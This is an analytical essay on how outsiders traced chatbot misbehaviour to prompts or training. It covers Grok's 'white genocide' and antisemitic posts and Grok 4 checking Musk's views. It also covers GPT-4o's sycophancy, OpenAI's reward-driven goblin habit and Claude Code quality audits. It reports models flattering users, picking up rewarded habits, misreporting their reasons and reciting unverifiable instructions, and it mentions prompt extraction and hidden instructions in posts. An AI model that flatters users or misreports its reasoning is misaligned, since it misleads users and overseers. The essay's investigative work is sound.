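On May 14, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. This conspiracy theory presents attacks on white farmers as a racial extermination campaign. One user, a baseball podcast, had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and another had posted a picture of a dog. When people complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised, then brought up South Africa again.

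People suspected Musk, who had repeatedly promoted the theory. The subject was also in the news because the Trump administration had resettled a group of white South Africans in the United States a few days earlier.

Grok appeared to confirm the suspicion, telling Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, that the instruction "conflicted with my core design". Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to produce what it called the exact wording, which Futurism reproduced. The text required Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", to acknowledge that the issue was complex, and to reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

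This wording fits the behaviour closely, but a model with its own strange replies in context could also generate a false instruction that fits them. Futurism noted that Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it had access to the speculation it seemed to confirm. The phrase about unrelated queries is particularly doubtful, because an instruction that only covered how to treat the topic might also have led to unrelated answers if it came before every reply.

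xAI then confirmed the main point. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not publish the text, so the recited version is plausible but unverified.

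The claim that the edit caused Grok's behaviour is well supported, even without an ablation. Replies about farm murders under pictures of dogs are too strange to be chance. They began on the day of the edit, and Grok seemed normal again the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The evidence is weaker for another incident on May 15, when Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect, since the prompt Grok recited reportedly encouraged scepticism of "mainstream narratives". xAI did not say whether the two incidents were connected.

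It also did not say who had made the edit or why. Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, and Grok replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That argument is reasonable, although an owner who can order a change openly can also ask someone to make it quickly, and that person might skip the review. Grok's reply is worthless as testimony, because Grok had no more access to xAI's internal investigation than it would have in August to X's reasons for suspending its account.

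xAI promised closer review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub stores each edit, called a commit, with its date and the lines that were added or removed. Outsiders no longer had to rely on Grok's recitations to find out what xAI had asked it to do, at least in principle.

### July: the antisemitic posts

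Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Tufekci recounts how one exchange began in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*. An account named Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and Grok remarked that people who spread such hatred often had Jewish surnames. When a user asked who could best deal with the problem, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question."

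This time the prompt was public. It included a line, added that weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's behaviour "appeared to stem from" the update that included this line. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". xAI deleted the line the same Tuesday, which made this explanation look stronger.

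Some observers thought the line was too mild to be the whole cause. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was very confident that adding it to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. He quoted another user, Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a much larger edit two days earlier that removed lines about treating X posts and search results with caution. thezvi also warned that a post addressed to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may omit whatever prompted the reply.

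xAI published its explanation late on Friday, July 11, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code outside the language model had started adding a block of old instructions to Grok's input. They stayed there for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, and it blamed three:

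- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- it should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- it should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already said

xAI's explanation of how the second and third lines affected Grok is plausible, even though neither line mentions politics. Grok replies on X within threads that other people have started. If a thread is full of hatred and Grok has to match its tone, be engaging and add something new, the easiest reply is more hatred. Musk had given a rougher version of this explanation on July 9, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

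None of the three lines is the one that the press had blamed. Neumann and colleagues give dates for the published edits, which can be set beside the times in xAI's statement:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 weekend | xAI adds the line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims to the published prompt |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific | A code update starts adding the old instructions |
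| July 8, about 3:13 p.m. Pacific | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X |
| July 9 (July 8 in US reports) | xAI deletes the published line about politically incorrect claims |
| July 12 | xAI adds "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated" |
| July 15 | xAI deletes a line about dry humour and vulgarity, and adds one that requires independence from Musk's stated beliefs |

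The two dates for the deletion probably reflect different time zones. If so, xAI deleted the line after switching off Grok's replies, and users could not compare Grok's behaviour immediately before and after the deletion.

The edit of July 12 is more informative. A company that thought the original line had caused the posts would hardly have restored a very similar one three days later. On July 11, Willison had also been surprised to find the original wording in the prompt of Grok 4, a new model. xAI evidently did not consider the line dangerous by itself. People who blamed it were probably wrong about which sentence mattered most, but they were right that xAI wanted a chatbot willing to offend, as both the restored line and the old one about offending people suggest.

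One of the lines xAI deleted on July 15 included the words "You never parrot the crap from context". That line would have addressed the fault xAI described, since a chatbot that doesn't repeat what it reads is less likely to echo a hateful thread. The company did not explain why it removed the line so soon.

xAI's account has gaps. It did not publish the results of its ablations, and did not say whether it had tested the old instructions without the published line. Two instructions can produce an effect together that neither would produce alone. thezvi also quotes earlier replies, in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and said that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood studios. His account suggests that these came before the worst posts. If Grok wrote any of them before 11 p.m. on July 7, the old instructions cannot have been responsible for those replies.

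The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That may be true of what changed on July 7, and thezvi supports it with reports that the private version of Grok had behaved normally. But the model still generated the content. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told Michigan Public that he was not surprised, because such models are first trained on unfiltered internet text. A model with better post-training might have refused to praise Hitler even under the same instructions.

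Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. xAI used the word "unauthorized" in its May statement about South Africa, but not in its July statement, which describes an "unintended action" by code. The difference matters for judging motive, because an unauthorised edit means somebody chose the words and broke a rule to insert them. According to xAI, the July instructions were written for an earlier version of Grok, and nobody meant to use them again.

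### July: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, while the other scandal was still in the news. Within a day or so, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning, and one of the comments in it read, "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) reports that this happened in fresh chats, which makes it unlikely that users had steered the model towards Musk earlier in the conversation.

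Willison bought a subscription to test it and asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, it searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and then answered "Israel". The search is better evidence than the reasons in the displayed text, because the system actually ran the search, whereas Hao and colleagues found that models often misreport why they gave an answer.

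Willison could not find a line about Musk in Grok 4's system prompt, which would have been the obvious explanation. Grok readily recited the prompt, which included an instruction to find sources from all sides on controversial questions but none to look for Musk's opinion. Willison then requested the instructions for its search tool, which did not mention Musk either. Recited text can be incomplete, but the prompt permitted Grok to share it on request, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reached the same conclusion.

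Willison guessed that the model was drawing an inference from the facts that it was Grok 4, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion, it searched for Musk's. A change of wording supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user had seen it search for earlier statements by Grok and then answer "Palestine". That search and the search for Musk's views would both make sense if the model was looking for evidence of "Grok's" opinion.

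On July 15 xAI gave nearly the same explanation in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched "to see what xAI or Elon Musk might have said" to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

Users were therefore right about the behaviour but apparently wrong that the prompt contained an instruction to do it. The prompt may still have contributed, because it began by stating that xAI had built the model. xAI could easily have tested this by removing that phrase, but it reported no such test. Post-training might also have rewarded answers that Musk would like, which no published prompt could rule out. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. The new line fits that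 view, although xAI would also have had reason to add it just because the searches were embarrassing.

The new line was a fix, like the goblin line in Codex. Someone who found Musk's name in the prompt that August without knowing the line's history might take it as evidence that xAI had been steering Grok towards his opinions.

xAI fixed a second fault at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and called itself "MechaHitler". Like Sydney in 2023, Grok was repeating its own publicity. xAI's remedy was a line telling it not to trust outside sources about its identity.

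### What the published edits could establish

The edit history was most useful for experiments. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under each of the prompts that xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

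This test is close to the ablation that outsiders can rarely run. A version sold to businesses, without the public prompt, was more neutral, which The Decoder took as a sign of deliberate editorial changes. But the test cannot recreate the exact model that answered users in May or June, and its results are only as reliable as the published prompts. Some answers also moved left, which suggests that whoever edited the prompts had limited control over the result.

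New England Public Media (2025) reports an exchange that is better evidence of motive than any of the four episodes. Grok had told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his well-known concerns. This doesn't prove that he ordered the edits of February or May, but it makes it hard to believe that he left Grok's political answers to his staff.

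A published prompt may differ from the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that xAI had blamed the July posts on a line about offending people, but that line did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Someone who relied on GitHub on July 8 would have examined the wrong text. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison argued that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Even automatic updates might have missed the July fault, because other code added the old instructions upstream of the chatbot. A full check would require a record of everything the model received before each reply.

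Northline could have the same problem. If it published its chatbot's prompt, a passenger could read the line about refunds, but only someone with access to the live system could confirm that no other software was adding to the prompt.

xAI also published its prompts unevenly across products. An anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month subscription, would not display its prompt. When asked whether it had instructions to keep the prompt secret, it answered yes. Willison first treated this as deliberate secrecy. That would have contradicted a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see them. Willison later added that a display fault might have hidden the text.

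An edit history shows when a line changed but not who asked for the change, since the engineer named on a commit may have been carrying out someone else's decision. xAI has released no internal messages or review records for February or May, so nobody outside the company can check whether the "unauthorized" edits lacked approval.

The lack of information about training is a larger gap. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI published prompts but not its training data or alignment methods (the ways it trains the model to behave as intended). A prompt history cannot explain cases like Grok's caution about Musk in April, when the prompt had supposedly not changed. It can at most show that an explanation based on the prompt is unlikely.

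### Responses, and the repository in 2026

Researchers mostly treated the episodes as a warning about how easily a company can steer a chatbot. *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, which TPM republished from The Conversation, called the May episode particularly alarming because someone could deliberately misuse the techniques meant to keep AI from causing harm. That reading assumes intent, and xAI's statement partly supports it. Someone did direct Grok to give a particular political answer, but may not have expected it to appear under unrelated posts, such as pictures of dogs.

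Ticong (2025) reports in *Grok's Meltdown* that, after the July posts, Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and a court ordered restrictions on Grok. The US Defense Department went ahead with a contract for AI services that month, and xAI announced a version of Grok for government use as part of it. Neither government's response required xAI to explain who had edited Grok's prompt in May.

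After the scandals, xAI kept the prompt repository online. It still listed the repository among its popular projects in October 2025, and *grok-prompts*, an entry in the SourcePulse directory of software projects, showed it as public in May 2026. Neither listing establishes that xAI has kept the files current. After the discrepancy of July 2025, a user would need both a recent date and some evidence that the text matched the live product to rely on them.

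In July 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, published the code of its programming tool Grok Build, including the system prompts. Willison found that the release was a single commit, so readers could see the tool's instructions as of that day but not how xAI had changed them before then.

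## OpenAI's flattering and goblin-loving models: instructions that were repairs

xAI's line about Musk's stated beliefs was a repair that a later reader could easily mistake for a cause. Users of OpenAI's models had the same difficulty twice. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter people, and observers blamed a sentence in its system prompt. In April 2026 users found a ban on goblins in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and tried to guess what it was for. According to OpenAI, the model had picked up its habit in training both times, and the company wrote new instructions to suppress it.

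### The flattery and the "vibe" line

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything. In one example highlighted by Willison (2025), a user proposed a business selling excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the user, advised investing $30,000 in it. Fortune reported that Altman conceded recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

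Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the hidden system prompt. When he announced a first fix, he wrote that "we originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had saved the prompt from before and after the fix, and a pseudonymous user known for extracting system prompts had both. The old version had an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one had an instruction to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

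This was better evidence than most users get. An employee had blamed the prompt, and the old prompt contained a line that could plausibly explain the behaviour, which the new one left out. Willison noted the next day that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but wrote that "in the absence of a denial" he had decided to believe it.

Willison later added a correction to his post, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause and that other observers thought it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI also seems to have kept using it elsewhere. *OpenAI o3 System Prompt 2025-06-02* (SokolskyNikita, 2025), an unofficial copy of another model's prompt from five weeks after the scandal, contains almost the same sentence. If OpenAI had thought the sentence was dangerous by itself, it would probably have removed it there too.

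### What OpenAI said about GPT-4o's training

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI published a fuller postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company combines several reward signals in post-training, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

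OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Independent research makes this account plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several relevant experiments. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer answers that match their own stated views, and that training on those preferences can make answers less truthful. In another, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including a version of GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they agreed with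 false beliefs more often. These experiments show that training can produce such a change, but not that it did so in April 2025.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A company can replace a prompt far faster than a model, so when training goes wrong, outsiders often see a new instruction first. If the chatbot then improves, they can easily conclude that the old instruction caused the problem.

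But OpenAI had both removed the "vibe" line and added an order against flattery, and the order could have improved the answers even if the old line had done nothing. The restored model doesn't show whether the old line had an effect either, because OpenAI brought it back after changing the prompt.

A proper test would run both the old and new models under both the old and new prompts. If the new model flattered people under the old prompt and the old model did not, the training made the difference. The new model's answers under the new prompt would then show how much the repair helped. To find out whether the "vibe" line contributed, a tester would also have to remove it without adding anything.

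OpenAI published no such results. Its denial, as Willison reports it, covered one phrase, but McLaughlin had blamed the system message in general. The postmortem does not say whether the update originally came with other changes to the prompt, as *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also points out. Training was probably the main cause of the flattery, but part of the old prompt may have made it worse.

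Some people rejected the explanation. A user on OpenAI's own forum quoted the company's talk of an improved personality and replied, "That's manipulation" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*). Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because of the reaction. He thought they were attributing to malice a mistake in training and testing. His impression from people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies was that they were not thinking about keeping users hooked.

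Those people had an interest in saying so. The Model Spec is better evidence, because OpenAI had discouraged sycophancy there before anyone complained. Lambert argues that such documents are more useful than leaked prompts because they let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a failure or a policy.

The most damaging evidence also comes from OpenAI's own account, which says that some of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI deliberately trained for users' approval and overrode a warning, but this doesn't show that anyone wanted the flattery.

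### The ban on goblins and what people made of it

On April 27, 2026, a user called arb8020 posted an extract from Codex's published files on X. The extract told GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The line appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026). OpenAI had published the file, so readers didn't have to rely on the model to recite its instructions, but the company had not explained the line.

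Users had been discussing the goblins for weeks by then. In March, pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT now used the word in almost every conversation, in phrases such as "legal goblins", and wondered what had happened in post-training. One commenter suggested that the word was a watermark OpenAI had made too noticeable. Another proposed that "goblin" was a compact metaphor for hidden complexity, much as engineers talk about gremlins in a machine. A third was reminded of an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher told Claude to keep returning to bananas without revealing why. The instruction that turned up in April told the model not to mention goblins, the opposite of what that comparison suggests.

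The discovery produced a new round of guesses:

- The creatures were canary words, planted to help detect attacks on the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* raised this idea but doubted it, since such words would probably be more random.
- OpenAI wanted attention. Nik Pash, who works on Codex, denied that it was a "marketing gimmick", although Altman joined in with a joke about training GPT-6 with "extra goblins".
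- The harness was responsible. *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins* suggested that models may misbehave more inside OpenClaw, a tool that lets them operate a computer and adds a lot of text to their prompts.
- Someone was trying to poison the training data, and the ban was a defence. *Why OpenAI's 'goblin' problem matters* (2026) mentions this among the wilder theories.
- The ban was an overreaction. A commenter suggested that a tester had seen "gremlins" a few times, did not know the old engineering joke, and banned every similar creature to be safe.

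Some Slashdot readers saw a motive in the prompt. One took the goblin ban as an example of how much OpenAI's managers control what people see, and worried about the same technique being applied to politicians or world events. Another read the nearby advice against emojis and long dashes as an attempt to disguise machine-written text. The first reader was right that a company can suppress a topic this way, but the goblin ban is no evidence that OpenAI was doing so for political reasons.

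Others wondered whether the ban itself was producing goblins, on the "pink elephant" theory that telling a model to avoid something makes it more likely to come up. LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, posted a chart of how often successive GPT models had mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and said it gave them no instruction against doing so. The models therefore had the habit without the ban, which is evidence against the theory as the main explanation.

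The blogger Scott Alexander came closest to OpenAI's later explanation. He guessed that a couple of the people rating answers loved goblin imagery, and that a quirk of training gave their ratings too much weight. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes his guess along with other theories, then describes a test that seemed to count against it.

The writer asked five GPT models four short questions, ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with Codex's system prompt. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten as its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", while GPT-5.5 never chose it. GPT-5.5 also never named a goblin when asked for a creature beginning with "G", or mentioned one when asked what it would discuss about fantasy and adventure. The writer concluded that these results counted against a habit from training, which should have shown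 up in the answers.

OpenAI's explanation contradicted that conclusion within days. The questions were a poor match for the complaints, which were about metaphors in ordinary, longer answers. The test was also small. If one answer in 50 mentioned a goblin, 30 answers in a row would contain none about 55% of the time. A negative result from a few dozen answers can't rule out much, which was also true of the failed replication of ChatGPT's winter laziness. The writer did call the study "surface-level".

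When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with Codex's system prompt. Something in that long prompt changed the answer, even though its only line about goblins told the model to avoid the subject.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI published its explanation on April 29. It had first clearly noticed the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model had become overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who kept seeing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include them when looking into the complaints. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI did not give the number of mentions, so the words may still have been rare.

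Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its average answer contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer from the rest of ChatGPT. If a general internet trend had caused the increase, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

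This personality had a hidden system prompt that instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy", to undercut pretension "through playful use of language", and to acknowledge and enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI conceded that this text partly explained the behaviour. Users of the Nerdy personality who suspected a hidden instruction were therefore partly right, although the parts OpenAI published don't mention goblins or any other creatures.

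But the prompt could not explain why mentions kept rising from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare answers written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, that figure should have been about half.

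That explained the goblins in the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the prompt. Training adjusts the same weights whichever personality is in use, so a habit rewarded in one can spread to the others.

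Training on the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Developers often use answers that a model produced in training as examples for further training. If the rewarded answers mentioned goblins more often, so did the examples, and the model learned to mention them even more. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were justified. This explains why the Codex prompt lists those creatures but not frogs.

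OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. Either the prompt or the trained habit could explain the drop, because removing the personality also removed the text that brought the habit out most strongly. GPT-5.5 is a better test of the two explanations. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

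GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 needed a faster fix, so OpenAI added the ban to Codex's instructions after employees noticed the goblins in testing. The repair may have been incomplete. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who said the model kept talking about goblins and gremlins after the update.

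### Telling a repair from a cause

A prohibition shows that somebody saw or expected a behaviour, but not where the behaviour came from. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its makers told it not to. This works well for the ban on raccoons and pigeons in Codex's prompt, because nobody would think of banning them unless the model had already mentioned them. It works less well for the same prompt's instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asks for them, which a careful engineer might write before anything had gone wrong.

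Three checks can help to distinguish a repair from a cause:

| Check | If the instruction is the cause | If it is a repair | The ban on goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first? | The instruction | The behaviour | Users complained in March, before the ban became public in April |
| What happens in products without it? | The behaviour is absent | The behaviour is present | LM Arena saw goblins without any ban |
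| What happens when someone removes it? | The behaviour fades | The behaviour grows | OpenAI published a command that removes it, but no counts |

The first check is easy to misuse. A ban may be missing from earlier instructions only because nobody had yet thought the behaviour worth forbidding. Ars Technica noticed that the instructions for earlier models did not contain the goblin ban and inferred that OpenAI was fighting a new problem. But the models had been mentioning goblins more often since GPT-5.1, and some users had noticed for at least a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The earlier instructions do show that the ban could not have caused the earlier mentions of goblins.

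The checks also have to be applied to one behaviour at a time, because an instruction that repairs one problem can cause another. Anthropic added a 100-word limit to Claude Code to reduce wordiness, but the limit made the tool perform worse. Northline added its line about refunds to stop the chatbot giving wrong sums, but the passenger mistook that line for the cause of the chatbot's evasiveness.

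A reader of the prompt cannot see any of this history. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell as saying that people write system prompts by starting with tests and then looking for a prompt that passes them. A sentence can therefore be in the prompt because of one failed test that the public never hears about. A dated note beside the goblin line about what employees had seen would have prevented most of the guessing.

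### What only OpenAI could see

Outsiders could have established that the goblin habit was real, that it preceded the ban, and that it appeared without the ban. They could not have found the reward behind it, because OpenAI needed internal records to do so. These showed which personality each ChatGPT user had chosen, the answers the model wrote in training, the scores the reward signals gave, and the examples OpenAI later reused. The GPT-4o postmortem also depends on unpublished material, including the tests that looked good and the testers' objections.

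People therefore have to take most of both accounts on OpenAI's word. There are reasons to believe the goblin account. It matches LM Arena's chart and users' complaints, it explains details such as the pigeons, and in it OpenAI admits a mistake. But OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the answers with creatures scored. It also reported no experiment that trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compared how often each version mentioned goblins, which would be the clearest proof.

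Less is known about the flattery, where OpenAI had more to lose. Its postmortem describes the new reward signal but gives no measurement of how much it contributed. John Pressman, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the company had made a minor mistake in releasing the model or had a much deeper problem, and he considered that uncertainty worse than the flattery.

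Outside researchers can study the general mechanism. Wu and colleagues cite work by Juzek and Ward on words such as "delve", which became oddly common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward's comparisons between models suggest that training on people's preferences contributed, but do not establish the exact mechanism. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also warn that we cannot tell from users' complaints how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many answers drew no comment and people in one thread influence each other.

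Even a detailed explanation can change when others retell it. *Why OpenAI's 'goblin' problem matters* dates the problem to "several years ago" and blames human trainers who over-rewarded fantasy creatures. OpenAI had first clearly seen the pattern five months earlier, and its post mentions no human trainers. The article also says OpenAI called the ban a "stopgap" until GPT-6, but the company's post does not use that word. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) says the instruction was in the code of ChatGPT's latest model, but it was a line of text in Codex's prompt. A ChatGPT user who relied on that article might think the ban had kept goblins out of an answer, although OpenAI had described adding it only to Codex.

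## Claude Code in 2026: developers who suspected deliberate weakening

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had evidence that people puzzling over ChatGPT's goblins lacked. The tool logs each session on the developer's computer, so anyone who thinks it has got worse can compare recent sessions with older ones. Developers complained of a decline in August and September 2025, and again, more loudly, in spring 2026. Both times Anthropic confirmed that something had gone wrong but denied weakening Claude on purpose.

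### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic had rejected earlier complaints of this kind. In April 2024, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton responded to one round by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software (reproduced in Willison, 2024). When users complained about a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's Alex Albert told them that its investigation "does not show any widespread issues", according to The Decoder. On August 30, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) reported a confirmed fault, but added that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

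But an unchanged file rules out only a change to the model itself. The three faults of 2025 were in the software around it, which sends requests to servers and picks each token. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, the routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, then many more after August 29, when Anthropic changed how it shared work between servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

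A developer's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one developer could get a long run of poor answers while a colleague got none. On Google's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. People who disagreed about whether Claude had got worse could all have been accurately describing their own experience.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which keeps its scores up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. On its status page, Anthropic later thanked users for detailed reports, which had helped it find the bugs and could do so even if users were wrong about the cause.

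### An audit of 6,852 session files

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub. She wrote that Claude Code had declined so far that nobody could trust it with complex engineering. VentureBeat reports that she supported this with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

The logs came from another developer. The user benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published the analysis and explained that Claude had produced it from his data. It covers January 30 to April 1 and four of his software projects:

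| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The proposed cause was that Claude had begun to reason less before acting. Claude Code used to store the text of this reasoning in its logs, but in early March the text began to disappear. The text was missing from 58% of reasoning entries on March 8, the day someone independently reported a decline, and from all of them starting March 12.

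Each entry still contained a coded "signature". In the 7,146 entries that had both a signature and text, the signature's length closely tracked the text's length, so the analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the missing text in the other entries. The typical entry fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and about 600 after March 12.

By these figures, most of the decline came before the reasoning text disappeared, so hiding the text could not have started the decline, though it could have concealed it.

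The comparison also has weaknesses. The percentages imply that the first period contained only about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the last. In early March benvanik went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, across ten projects, and new projects might need different amounts of reading. But this expansion cannot explain the steepest sustained fall, from 5.2 files read per edit to 2.8, which happened earlier, in mid-February.

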